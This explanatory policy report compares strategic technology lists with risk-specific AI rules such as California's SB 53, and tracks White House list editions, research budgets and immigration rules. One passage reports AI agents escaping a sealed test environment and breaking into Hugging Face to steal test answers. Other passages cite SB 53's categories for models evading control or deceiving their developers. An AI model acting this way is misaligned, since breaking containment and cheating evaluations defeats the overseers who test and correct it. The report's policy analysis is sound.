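# Governing AI through strategic technology lists or through rules about specific risks

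## What is a technology list, and what is a risk-specific rule?

A strategic technology list is an official list of technologies that a government considers important to its security or economy. Many of these lists include artificial intelligence (AI). Governments use them to steer research money, immigration, investment and exports. Governments can also govern AI through risk-specific rules, which are laws that name a particular harm, such as a model helping somebody make a biological weapon, and give a particular company the duty to prevent it. The same AI model can come under both, and the two approaches sometimes overlap. In June 2026, for example, the United States used export law, which works largely through lists, to stop access to two AI models in a dispute over their safety.

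The lists draw on two older ideas, dual-use technology and industrial policy. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. AI easily qualifies, since a model that helps a company find security holes in its own software can also help an intruder find them. Industrial policy is government action to build up chosen industries or technologies, for instance through subsidies or public purchasing. A government that thinks about AI in both ways will want to expand it at home and limit its rivals' access to it.

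### Priority lists and control lists

Those two wishes produce two kinds of list, which people often confuse because the same technologies tend to appear on both. A priority list guides spending, hiring and diplomacy, but forbids nothing by itself. One example is the White House's Critical and Emerging Technologies List, which dates from 2020 and was last revised in August 2026. A control list has legal force, so a company may need a government licence before it exports a listed item or shares it with certain people. The main American control list for dual-use goods, software and technology is the Commerce Control List, run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department.

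When a government declares AI a "critical technology", the effect depends on which list AI is on. A priority list may help a laboratory win a grant, while a control list may reduce a company's foreign sales.

Officials often create control lists because they fear some harm, especially the spread of weapons. But the entries describe items, commonly by technical performance, and the legal consequences come from transferring an item to someone else. The lists mostly don't cover how carefully the maker builds and tests the item at home.

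### The parts of a risk-specific rule

A risk-specific rule starts from the harm and works back to somebody who can prevent it. It has six parts:

- the harm itself
- the trigger, meaning the event or measurement that brings a duty into force
- the duty, and who bears it
- the evidence that person must produce
- the checker, who examines the evidence
- the penalty for failing

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) gives an example from European meat inspection, where the harm is food poisoning. If an inspector finds a sign of risk when examining an animal or carcass, it must be examined further. The evidence is the presence or absence of bacteria such as *Salmonella*.

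"Risk-based regulation" is a more common but looser phrase. Fry finds no agreed definition of it, only a resemblance among systems in which regulators rank risks and put their effort where the risk is greatest. The regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, whom Fry follows, give such a regulator five tasks: deciding who or what is at risk, deciding how much risk is tolerable, assessing the risk, sorting it into categories, and matching those categories to institutions and resources. A legislature can write a risk-specific rule and still leave several of these tasks to the companies it regulates, as California did.

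### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The harm goes by the name "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

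- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

SB 53 does not count falls in share prices as damage. It also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere and the "lawful activity of the federal government". The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so this state safety rule leaves room for the national-security interests that strategic technology lists serve.

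Coverage depends on two thresholds. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (individual arithmetic steps), including any later fine-tuning. Whoever trains one is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply to this group.

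A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.) The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers need only produce a short report on each new model, with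 details such as its release date and intended uses.

Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 is least specific about evidence. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Of Black and Baldwin's five tasks, the legislature decided who and what is at risk, and left the company to decide how much risk is tolerable and to assess it. A company violates the law if it breaks its own framework, so a demanding framework is binding, but a company could seemingly comply by publishing an undemanding one and following it. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project has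 already accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required at that level of hacking ability.

No one routinely checks compliance, either. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state Attorney General. SB 53 does protect employees who work on these risks and speak up. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026).

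Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face this fine.

Defenders of SB 53 see its light touch as an advantage. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench bad rules and those who wait may leave people exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies generate evidence that later laws can use. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also favours starting with compulsory transparency, arguing that AI changes too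 fast for detailed rules. New York and Illinois now have similar laws.

That defence depends on the evidence reaching the state, and in July 2026 it did not. OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped a sealed environment during an internal test of hacking ability. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that three of the four categories of critical safety incident in SB 53 require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and only if the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". They thought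 it unclear whether the break-in met all of those conditions.

A deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office added that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the text, but it also means the public learned of the break-in because OpenAI and Hugging Face chose to disclose it.

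### One model, three instruments

Suppose a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that AI is on a priority list and that a control list covers the weights of models trained with this many operations.

| | Priority list | Control list | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company do? | Nothing. It may find public money or skilled-worker visas easier to get. | Get a licence, where one applies, before sending the weights abroad or releasing them to a foreign person at home. | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk summaries, report critical safety incidents. |
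| When? | No deadline | Before the transfer | At release, every three months for internal use, and within 15 days of discovering an incident |
| Who checks? | Nobody checks the company. | BIS, through licensing and enforcement | The Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the Attorney General can sue. |
| What if the model never leaves the building? | Nothing changes. | No duty, unless foreign staff get access to the weights | The framework, internal-use summaries and incident reports are still due. |

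The bottom row matters most for safety because a company can fully comply with a control list by keeping its model in its home country, however the model behaves there.

### Where the line blurs

Real instruments don't divide as neatly as the table suggests. SB 53 is a risk-specific rule, but it uses a list-like threshold to decide which models it covers. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations describes the model and has no direct connection to harm. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is exempt from every duty described above, whatever it can do, while a harmless model just over the threshold is not. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

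The thresholds are therefore provisional. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change them, starting by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether a company can tell before training whether the rule will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Anyone drafting a control list would want its entries to meet the same two tests.

Technology lists can also work like risk-specific rules. An export licence can depend on end use, meaning who will receive the item and what they will do with it. Officials might let a chip go to a hospital but refuse to let the same chip go to a weapons laboratory. They are then judging a risk, and the list mainly brings the transaction to their attention.

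### Regulating the technology or its uses

These details reflect a general argument over whether the law should regulate a technology itself or its uses and their consequences.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make a strong case for regulating AI by its uses and consequences. Older AI systems did one job each, such as scoring loan applicants or sorting job candidates, and raised a common set of worries about fairness and accountability. A general-purpose model can do many jobs with different risks. It may produce unsuitable content when writing children's stories, invent facts or leak client secrets when drafting legal documents, and introduce security flaws when writing code. A rule about the model itself has to leave out these specifics and rely on computing power and model size, which regulators like because they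 are easy to measure, but which are often poor proxies for harm. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting rules as "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend that regulators use technical proxies sparingly and examine every link in the chain that leads to a harm. Existing law already covers many of the uses, including hiring, lending and housing.

The best argument for regulating the technology is that some dangers arise before customers use it. No customer was using OpenAI's unreleased model when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena expect this to happen again, because developers will be the first to use their most capable models and may run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. They want the law to focus less on release and more on what happens inside companies beforehand. Rules about lending or legal advice would not help there, and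 rules that apply only after harm would come too late.

Uncertainty supports the same conclusion. Fry, drawing on Black, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or size of the bad outcomes, which makes it hard to base a rule on measured risk. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating AI* a related criticism from other scholars, that regulating by anticipated risk tends to treat adoption of the technology as inevitable and can obscure the harms that are hardest to quantify. This second criticism applies equally to rules about uses, so it is more a reason for caution about risk rules in general than a reason to regulate models.

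California's government has been moving towards regulating the technology itself. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), released in November, would have the state set its own baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict a way of making AI, regardless of its intended use.

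The disagreement is probably narrower than it looks. Wang and colleagues' objection is strongest where a technical measure is the whole rule. In SB 53, the computing threshold only determines who must report, and much of the rest of the rule depends on a definition of harm. The argument for regulating the technology also supports strategic technology lists less than one might expect. Arnold and Llerena want governments to know how a model behaves inside the company that built it. A priority list doesn't give them that information, and a control list mainly governs who else may have the model.

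Lists may still help with safety indirectly, by giving officials expertise, information or leverage they would otherwise lack. They may also draw attention and political will away from safety, because a government that prizes a technology may hesitate to restrain the companies building it. This raises two questions. How does listing a technology affect the research, people and trade around it? And does treating AI mainly as a listed technology weaken oversight of its risks?

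## Why is AI on strategic technology lists, and what does the American entry say?

Governments seldom explain why they put a particular technology on a strategic list. The White House's Critical and Emerging Technologies List briefly defines such technologies by their importance to national security, then names them with little further explanation. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) proposes a test for what counts as strategic, because they think people use the word loosely and sometimes only to advance an agenda.

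### What makes a technology strategic

The test relies on externalities, the economist's word for costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. A company that invests in a technology counts its own profits and ignores most of the benefit to everybody else, so it tends to invest less than the country would want. Ding and Dafoe combine this idea with two others:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

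Importance is an asset's military or economic value. Externality is the extent to which companies and armed forces, each following its own interests, will fail to look after the asset properly. Nationalization is the degree to which the side effects stay with one country and its allies instead of spreading to rivals. The term does not refer to state ownership here.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a score near zero on any one of them brings the whole product close to zero. Bread is important, but bakers supply enough of it without national security policy. A malaria vaccine is also important, and companies may well invest too little in it, but its benefits would go to patients in any country. Neither is strategic in this sense, although a government may have good reasons to care about both.

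Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic:

- **Cumulative:** early leads grow, because scale, experience and high entry costs keep latecomers out.
- **Infrastructure:** the technology improves many other industries or military systems at once, as electricity did.
- **Dependency:** a country relies on a few suppliers who could cut it off, and the companies that buy from them don't count that danger in the price. Oil is the familiar example.

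### How AI scores

AI is easily important enough for a strategic technology list. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, names undersea warfare, space, and "AI and autonomy" as three priority areas for battlefield dominance.

The infrastructure argument is also strong, because a model that speeds up drug discovery, accounting and software development produces gains that its developer cannot charge for in full. The difficulty is nationalization, because those gains spread to other countries. Analysts at oiip, the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, find that open-source models have consistently closed the gap with the best models within months, which keeps advanced AI within reach of second-tier states. If that continues, an American breakthrough will soon help other countries as well. Such quick catch-up also weakens the cumulative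 argument, since a lead that rivals can close in months is not growing much. The analysts qualify their finding with "for now", because the leading companies are trying hard to stop others from replicating their models.

Dependency is a stronger reason to list the layers underneath AI models than the models themselves. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. A country can buy oil from several markets, but oiip notes that one or two firms control several layers of the AI supply chain. Russell and McGravey (2025), in *Digital oil*, still compare AI and chips to oil rather than nuclear technology, because private companies dominate the business and its supply chains are fragile. The danger of coercion is probably greatest for countries that buy their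 AI from abroad. American officials worry more about rivals gaining access to American systems and supply chains.

AI is several assets with different scores. Advanced chips score high on dependency and military applications score high on importance, while a model that anyone can copy scores low on nationalization. A list entry that reads "artificial intelligence" treats them alike. Ding and Dafoe discuss the critical-technology lists that American officials drew up in the 1980s and 1990s, and they warn against going straight from the label "strategic" to industrial policy. Their formula suggests first asking which externality is at work, since a subsidy might correct underinvestment but would do little about dependence on a single foreign supplier.

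The formula also helps explain why a list based on it can leave out some of AI's dangers. Harm to bystanders is also an externality, and companies may well spend too little on preventing it. But much of the worst harm would be shared across countries. If a model helped somebody start a pandemic, America's rivals would suffer along with everyone else, so the nationalization score would be low and the danger would not count as strategic, much like the malaria vaccine. A government could apply the test correctly and still need another instrument for such harms.

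In its 2026 strategy, the White House acknowledges that approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could bring "fundamentally new opportunities and threats". Its response is for the United States to lead in the technology, on the grounds that leadership makes a surprise breakthrough less likely. It treats being caught by surprise as the main threat. The strategy allows for "cooperative mutual restraint" between rivals in some areas, but its examples are biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction in space, not AI.

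### Four editions of the list

The list began as an annex to the White House's *National Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2020). It had 20 areas that federal departments had identified as priorities for their missions. The AI entry consisted of the two words "Artificial Intelligence", between agricultural technologies and autonomous systems.

The strategy around the annex had two aims, to promote American technology and to protect it. One protective action was to make sure that export laws adequately covered the listed technologies, so officials expected from the start that this priority list would influence control lists. They also planned to "manage risk" in technologies that were widespread or too new to judge, by which they meant gauging the implications for national security, not preventing accidents.

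The White House promised to update the list every year, but it published new editions in February 2022, February 2024 and August 2026. By 2024 officials had set a looser two-year schedule, and the 2026 edition was late even for that.

The first revision was the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2022) from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. Eighteen departments, agencies and White House offices took part. They cut the list to 19 areas and added subfields to each. AI has seven subfields, the last of which is "Safe and/or secure AI".

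The Council also said that, because the list focused on core technologies, it did not highlight goals that applied to all of them, such as "the responsible development and deployment of cyber-secure and resilient technologies". Officials called these goals critical to everything on the list. This is a sensible way to organise a list, but it means the Council deliberately left responsible development off it.

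The National Science and Technology Council's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), which had 18 areas and ten AI subfields, no longer included that explanation. Most of the changes were small. *White House Tweaks List of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Ambrose, 2024) lists generative AI among the few completely new subfields.

The 2026 edition is Appendix A of the August strategy. Congress requires such a strategy after each new National Security Strategy, but according to Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, this was the first with that title since 1995. Appendix A has 14 areas, the count given in Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*. Some press reports, including The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*, incorrectly give 15.

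Mergers account for half of the list's fall from 18 areas to 14, as officials combined manufacturing with materials and AI with autonomous systems. They dropped gas turbine engines and human-machine interfaces as areas, though they kept brain-computer interfaces under computing. They also narrowed clean energy to nuclear energy and tightened the list's definition, from technologies that are "potentially significant" to national security to those that are or may become "critically important" to it.

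### The AI entry, line by line

The AI area grew from ten subfields to twelve, partly because it merged with autonomous systems. This table matches the 2024 entries with their nearest equivalents in 2026.

| 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machine learning; deep learning; reinforcement learning | No separate entries; the nearest is "techniques to enable next-generation AI systems, such as continual learning" |
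| Sensory perception and recognition | Perception, recognition, and sensor fusion |
| Planning, reasoning, and decision making | The same |
| Foundation models; generative AI systems | Foundation models, including large language, multimodal, and world systems |
| Synthetic data approaches | None |
| AI assurance and assessment techniques | None |
| Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use | Interpretability and control; adversarial robustness and AI security |
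| None | Multi-agent systems and swarm intelligence; autonomous agent identification and authentication |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies (in a separate area) | Distributed and privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Robotics, uncrewed systems, and autonomous command and control (in a separate area) | Robotics and embodied intelligence; autonomous systems, now including cyber; autonomous command and control |

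The word "safety" appears nowhere in Appendix A, but the administration hasn't necessarily dropped the subject. Interpretability and control, two of the terms that replaced the vague phrase "Technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use", are recognisable branches of safety research. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Control, as safety researchers use the word, means keeping an AI system within limits even if it is inclined to break them. But the White House doesn't define "control", and next to entries on swarms and military command it might only mean that operators can steer their machines.

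Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs designed to fool a system. Agent identification, which is new, would let people tell which AI agent is acting and perhaps on whose behalf. That could matter a good deal when agents work unsupervised online.

The more worrying loss is "AI assurance and assessment techniques", the methods for testing whether a system works as its maker claims. Rules about specific risks depend on these methods for evidence, and evidence was the weakest part of California's SB 53. Interpretability may eventually provide better evidence, but regulators need usable tests now.

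Every edition since 2022 lists safety as a field of research in which the United States should be strong. The 2026 entry might encourage an agency to fund research on interpreting models, but it does not change the obligations of a company about to release a model it cannot interpret.

This still has some value, because a legislature can hardly require a reliable test that nobody has invented, and public money may help produce one sooner. Safety research also fits Ding and Dafoe's idea of an underfunded good, since a company that learns how its models work internally captures only part of the benefit. The strategy urges agencies to spend where the private sector has less incentive to do so. By that standard, interpretability has a stronger case for federal money than building larger language models.

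### What agencies are supposed to do with it

The 2020 list was explicitly a list of priorities, but in the next two editions, in 2022 and 2024, the Council warned readers in identical words not to treat the document as "a priority list for either policy development or funding". Agencies "may consult" it when planning research, competing for foreign talent or protecting sensitive technology. In announcing the 2024 edition, the White House (2024) described the list as support for technological leadership and a resource for working with allies.

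Officials used the list to set priorities anyway. Ambrose reported that an executive order on AI relied on it to define which experts should have an easier time getting a visa, and that the White House had picked some of the listed technologies as a focus for its work on international standards. According to Tom's Hardware, agencies also consult the list when they write export rules, screen foreign investment, vet research proposals and set research budgets.

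The White House dropped the disclaimer in 2026. Agencies "should include, within their R&D activities, a dedicated focus" on maintaining American leadership in the listed areas, and should give priority to applying these technologies in national security work. The strategy also tells agencies to favour the Appendix A areas when they form partnerships with companies on early- and mid-stage development.

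That is a real change, but "should" is much weaker than "must". The instruction has no budget, deadline or penalty, and Congress still decides the funding. A separate White House memorandum sets research budget priorities for the 2028 fiscal year. An agency that already pays for AI research could probably satisfy the new wording by pointing to its existing programmes.

### The missing open-weight models

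Most of the public argument over the new list has been about the absence of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The journalist Patrick Tucker was the first to object. In *What Trump's tech strategy means for the military* (2026), he criticised the strategy for "a glaring omission". According to The Next Web's summary, Tucker thinks the White House has sided with a few well-connected companies and their energy-hungry approach to AI, at the expense of cheaper alternatives that researchers increasingly prefer. The omission is awkward because digital assets and brain-computer interfaces are both on the list.

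Tucker drew on Schiffer's *America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* (2026), which argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. The evidence is the spread of Chinese open models, which made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the past year. Developers have built more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. These figures support the view that open models are strategically important, but they are weaker evidence about the list, because the essay never mentions the August strategy.

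The dispute also concerns safety, as Schiffer outlines in the Just Security essay. Supporters believe that open weights speed up development and let many people look for flaws. Opponents fear that users will retrain the models for harmful purposes, and that the developer's safeguards will vanish once the weights are public. Adding "open-weight models" to a list of technologies in which America must lead would settle only whether to promote them, and somebody would still have to decide what a developer should test before an irreversible release.

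The omission of open weights probably means less than Tucker suggests. The White House says in Appendix A that the subfields "illustrate" each area and "are not meant to be comprehensive". That caveat is new, as the 2022 and 2024 editions presented their subfields as describing each area's scope. It is also a reason not to make too much of the loss of the entry on assurance. No earlier edition mentioned open weights, so officials did not remove them. The term "foundation models" covers both open and closed models, and openness is more a way of releasing a model than a separate technology.

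Other statements by the administration suggest support for open-source AI. VentureBeat's *Why open-source AI became an American national priority* reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 made encouraging open-source and open-weight AI a priority. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that in August 2026, around the time of the new strategy, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the government wanted American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world. It also reports that the White House had excluded open-weight models from its voluntary security testing. The list does not mention that the administration is promoting these models abroad while excluding them from a check it offers for others.

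A more detailed document may still clear this up. The strategy commits the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council to coordinating plans for the listed technologies "at the next level of detail". Each plan should explain how the United States can advance the strategy in that area and account for competitors' likely moves. The White House set no date for the plans and did not ask for them to cover the risks the technology itself creates.

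No AI plan under the August strategy seems to have appeared so far. In October the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still presented the Action Plan of July 2025, which is more than a year older than the list.

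## What does listing change for research money and immigration?

Putting a technology on a priority list does not fund research on it. Federal research money still has to pass through a yearly budget that takes well over a year to put together, and officials or Congress can drop a listed technology at several points. Immigration officers can act on a list much sooner because they decide one case at a time and can accept the list as evidence.

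### How a priority becomes a budget

The White House starts the process with a memorandum telling agencies which research to favour. Agencies then write their requests, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) combines them into the President's budget, and Congress decides how much each agency gets. The agencies choose projects only after that.

*Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, 2026) gives the current instructions, which cover the fiscal year that begins in October 2027. Michael Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Russell Vought directs OMB. In July 2026 they named eight technologies among the administration's strategic priorities, starting with AI. All eight are also on the Critical and Emerging Technologies List that the White House published the following month, but Kratsios and Vought do not cite any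 edition of the list.

Kratsios and Vought attach no dollar amount to AI, and they ask agencies to account for the guidance "as appropriate". Their firmest demand was that agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more submit an action plan within 90 days. But that plan covers how agencies run their grants, for instance by offering longer awards and more prizes, and Kratsios and Vought explicitly excluded the budget priorities from it.

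Most of the AI guidance is about using AI, not improving or understanding it. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to support the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. They want AI models built for particular sciences, better scientific datasets, and laboratories where AI systems propose and run experiments. They don't want the programme to crowd areas of AI research where private money is already plentiful. A physicist who trains a model to simulate fusion reactions fits the memo better than a computer scientist who wants to improve chatbots.

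Agencies are sensible to leave alone research that companies already fund, and this matches Ding and Dafoe's argument about underinvestment. By the same reasoning, agencies should favour research on testing and understanding AI models, but the AI passages for 2028 don't mention interpretability, model security or evaluation methods.

In its fiscal 2027 memo on research priorities, the White House (2025) put world leadership in critical and emerging technologies first. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, the AI research it wanted included interpretability, security, and better ways to measure and evaluate AI systems. The White House kept interpretability on its August 2026 list, and the fiscal 2028 memo encourages basic computer science in general, so an agency can still justify paying for such work. But its argument to OMB will be weaker than it was under the 2027 memo.

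Congress also has its own list. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 sets out "key technology focus areas" to guide research agencies. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's background paper for a July 2026 hearing, compares this list with the current priorities of the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of university computer science research. All four NSF priorities are on the list: AI, quantum information science, biotechnology, and advanced materials and manufacturing.

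The same Act authorised $18.9 billion for the NSF in fiscal 2027. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. The President requested just under $4 billion for that year, about a fifth of the authorised amount, so even a list written into law gave AI research little protection from a proposed cut.

### How much AI receives

Federal agencies have counted their AI research spending in a standard way only since the fiscal 2020 budget. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, traces the practice to an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. Making AI a priority therefore made the spending easier to see, whether or not it also led agencies to spend more.

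The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has the latest government-wide figures. It separates core AI research from AI work within other computing projects, such as robotics or medical data analysis.

| Millions of dollars | 2024, actual | 2025, estimated | 2026, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI research | 2,237 | 2,357 | 1,834 |
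| AI work within other computing research | 1,674 | 1,834 | about 990 |
| All computing research, including both | 11,218 | 11,631 | 7,832 |

The National Science and Technology Council presents the 2026 request as a strategic investment, but it would cut total AI funding by about a third, from $4.2 billion to $2.8 billion. AI's status as a priority may have given its core research some protection, since funding for that part would fall by 22 per cent, compared with 35 per cent for the rest of computing research. Funding for research on how people interact with computers would fall by almost half, from $715 million to $367 million. That could matter for safety, because some of AI's harms depend on how people use it.

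The last column overstates the cut because it shows what the White House requested in May 2025, not what agencies spent. Congress rejected much of that request. According to the American Institute of Physics, the White House proposed $3.9 billion for the NSF and Congress provided $8.75 billion.

The totals also depend on what officials count as AI. The Council's tables put the NSF's AI request for 2026 at about $517 million, while the NSF put it at $655 million. For 2024 the Council's figure is higher, at $825 million compared with $636 million in the NSF's own count. Anyone using these numbers to judge whether the government is "investing in AI" should probably allow for an error of about a quarter in either direction.

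For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed a similar cut to the NSF. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes $655 million for AI, the same amount as it requested for 2026. The agency has named AI a "Frontier Initiative", its term for the fields of highest strategic importance. But the computer science directorate would receive $346 million, down from $933 million in 2025, and the directorate for social, behavioural and economic sciences would receive nothing.

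AI would then take up about a sixth of the NSF's regular budget, compared with about 7 per cent in 2024. But the House Science Committee notes that all four priority areas, including AI, would get less money than the NSF had planned to spend on them in 2025. The NSF expects to fund 7 per cent of the proposals it receives, down from 18 per cent. AI researchers might well find it harder to get a grant than before, even if theirs is the agency's most favoured field.

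The Energy Department's proposed funding is concentrated in the same way. Buntz (2026), in *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*, reports that the 2027 budget request includes $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers but would cut overall spending outside defence by 10 per cent. According to Duke University's *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, the money would buy seven machines for the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, while the department's science office would lose 13 per cent of its funding.

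Research money can be delayed even after Congress approves it. At a budget hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, according to Scientific American.

The list by itself probably caused little of this. The same few White House offices help write the list, the yearly priorities and the budget, so all three may simply reflect one administration's enthusiasm for AI. Quantum technology and biotechnology provide a rough check. Both are also on the White House list and on Congress's, so if listing alone protected a field, they should have done well too. But the 2027 request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, would cut quantum work by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million while increasing AI work by $17 million.

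### Money for testing AI

That increase at NIST is the best example of a strategic priority also paying for safety work. NIST's AI activities would grow from $56 million to $73 million, under a new budget heading for critical and emerging technologies. Nearly all of the extra money would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government. CAISI's budget would reach $27 million. The new money would include:

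- $11 million to evaluate American and foreign AI systems for their capabilities, vulnerabilities and threats to national security
- $5 million for research on frontier models and published evaluations of them, and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values"

The request would also support 34 new staff for NIST's AI work. Regulators need this kind of expertise to check companies' claims, and California's SB 53 has no equivalent. The White House list no longer includes "AI assurance and assessment techniques," but the request would partly make up for that by paying for assessment.

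There are two reasons for caution. The supercomputers would cost more than forty times as much as CAISI, and the administration justifies the increase as a way to speed up innovation and help American companies dominate foreign competitors. Finding a serious flaw in a leading American model would serve safety but could work against that aim. Although the money would buy better tests, companies wouldn't have to take them or act on bad results.

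### Conditions on the money

The government has tightened the rules on research funding because it regards the research as strategic. Under a 2021 presidential memorandum, institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science money must certify that they run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. The CHIPS and Science Act also requires researchers to certify that they don't belong to a "malign" foreign talent programme, meaning a scheme through which a foreign government recruits scientists to obtain their work.

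The White House's August 2026 strategy proposes to go further by barring high-risk organisations, such as companies on the government's list of Chinese military companies, from receiving basic research money. It would also track indirect recipients of grants and develop automated vetting of research proposals, with continuous monitoring of funded projects where appropriate.

These conditions resemble a risk-specific rule. They name a harm, which is theft or misuse of research by a foreign government, and they give universities a duty, a form of evidence and a penalty, which could be the loss of funding. But they only cover harm that comes from knowledge reaching the wrong people. A university can meet all these conditions while its researchers train a model that would help any user design a toxin.

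Agencies could use the same procedures to address other harms. They already read every proposal, and many of their grantees have compliance offices. An agency could require a team that trains a model on biological data to test it for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Testing would take time and add paperwork, and Kratsios and Vought are asking agencies to reduce both. The requirement would still be modest compared with the monitoring that the White House is proposing for foreign ties.

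### A green card without an employer

Listing a technology can also make it easier for a foreign researcher to stay in the United States. Professionals who want a green card, which gives permanent residence, usually need an employer to sponsor them. The employer advertises the job and has to show that no able, willing and qualified American is available. This can take two years, and the worker generally has to stay with the sponsor.

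A national interest waiver removes both the job offer and the recruitment test. Congress created it in 1990 for people with advanced degrees or exceptional ability. USCIS's *National Interest Waivers for Advanced Degree Professionals or Persons of Exceptional Ability*, a notice from U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services, gives the three things that an applicant must show:

1. The proposed work has substantial merit and national importance.
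2. The applicant is well positioned to advance it.
3. On balance, the United States would benefit from waiving the job offer and the recruitment test.

The test comes from a 2016 USCIS decision, and for years it was unclear how scientists and engineers could meet it. In January 2022 the agency published guidance for people with advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). As IFP's *Updates to the National Interest Waiver process* explains, officers now give particular weight, under all three parts of the test, to an advanced degree related to a critical and emerging technology. They identify those technologies from White House lists.

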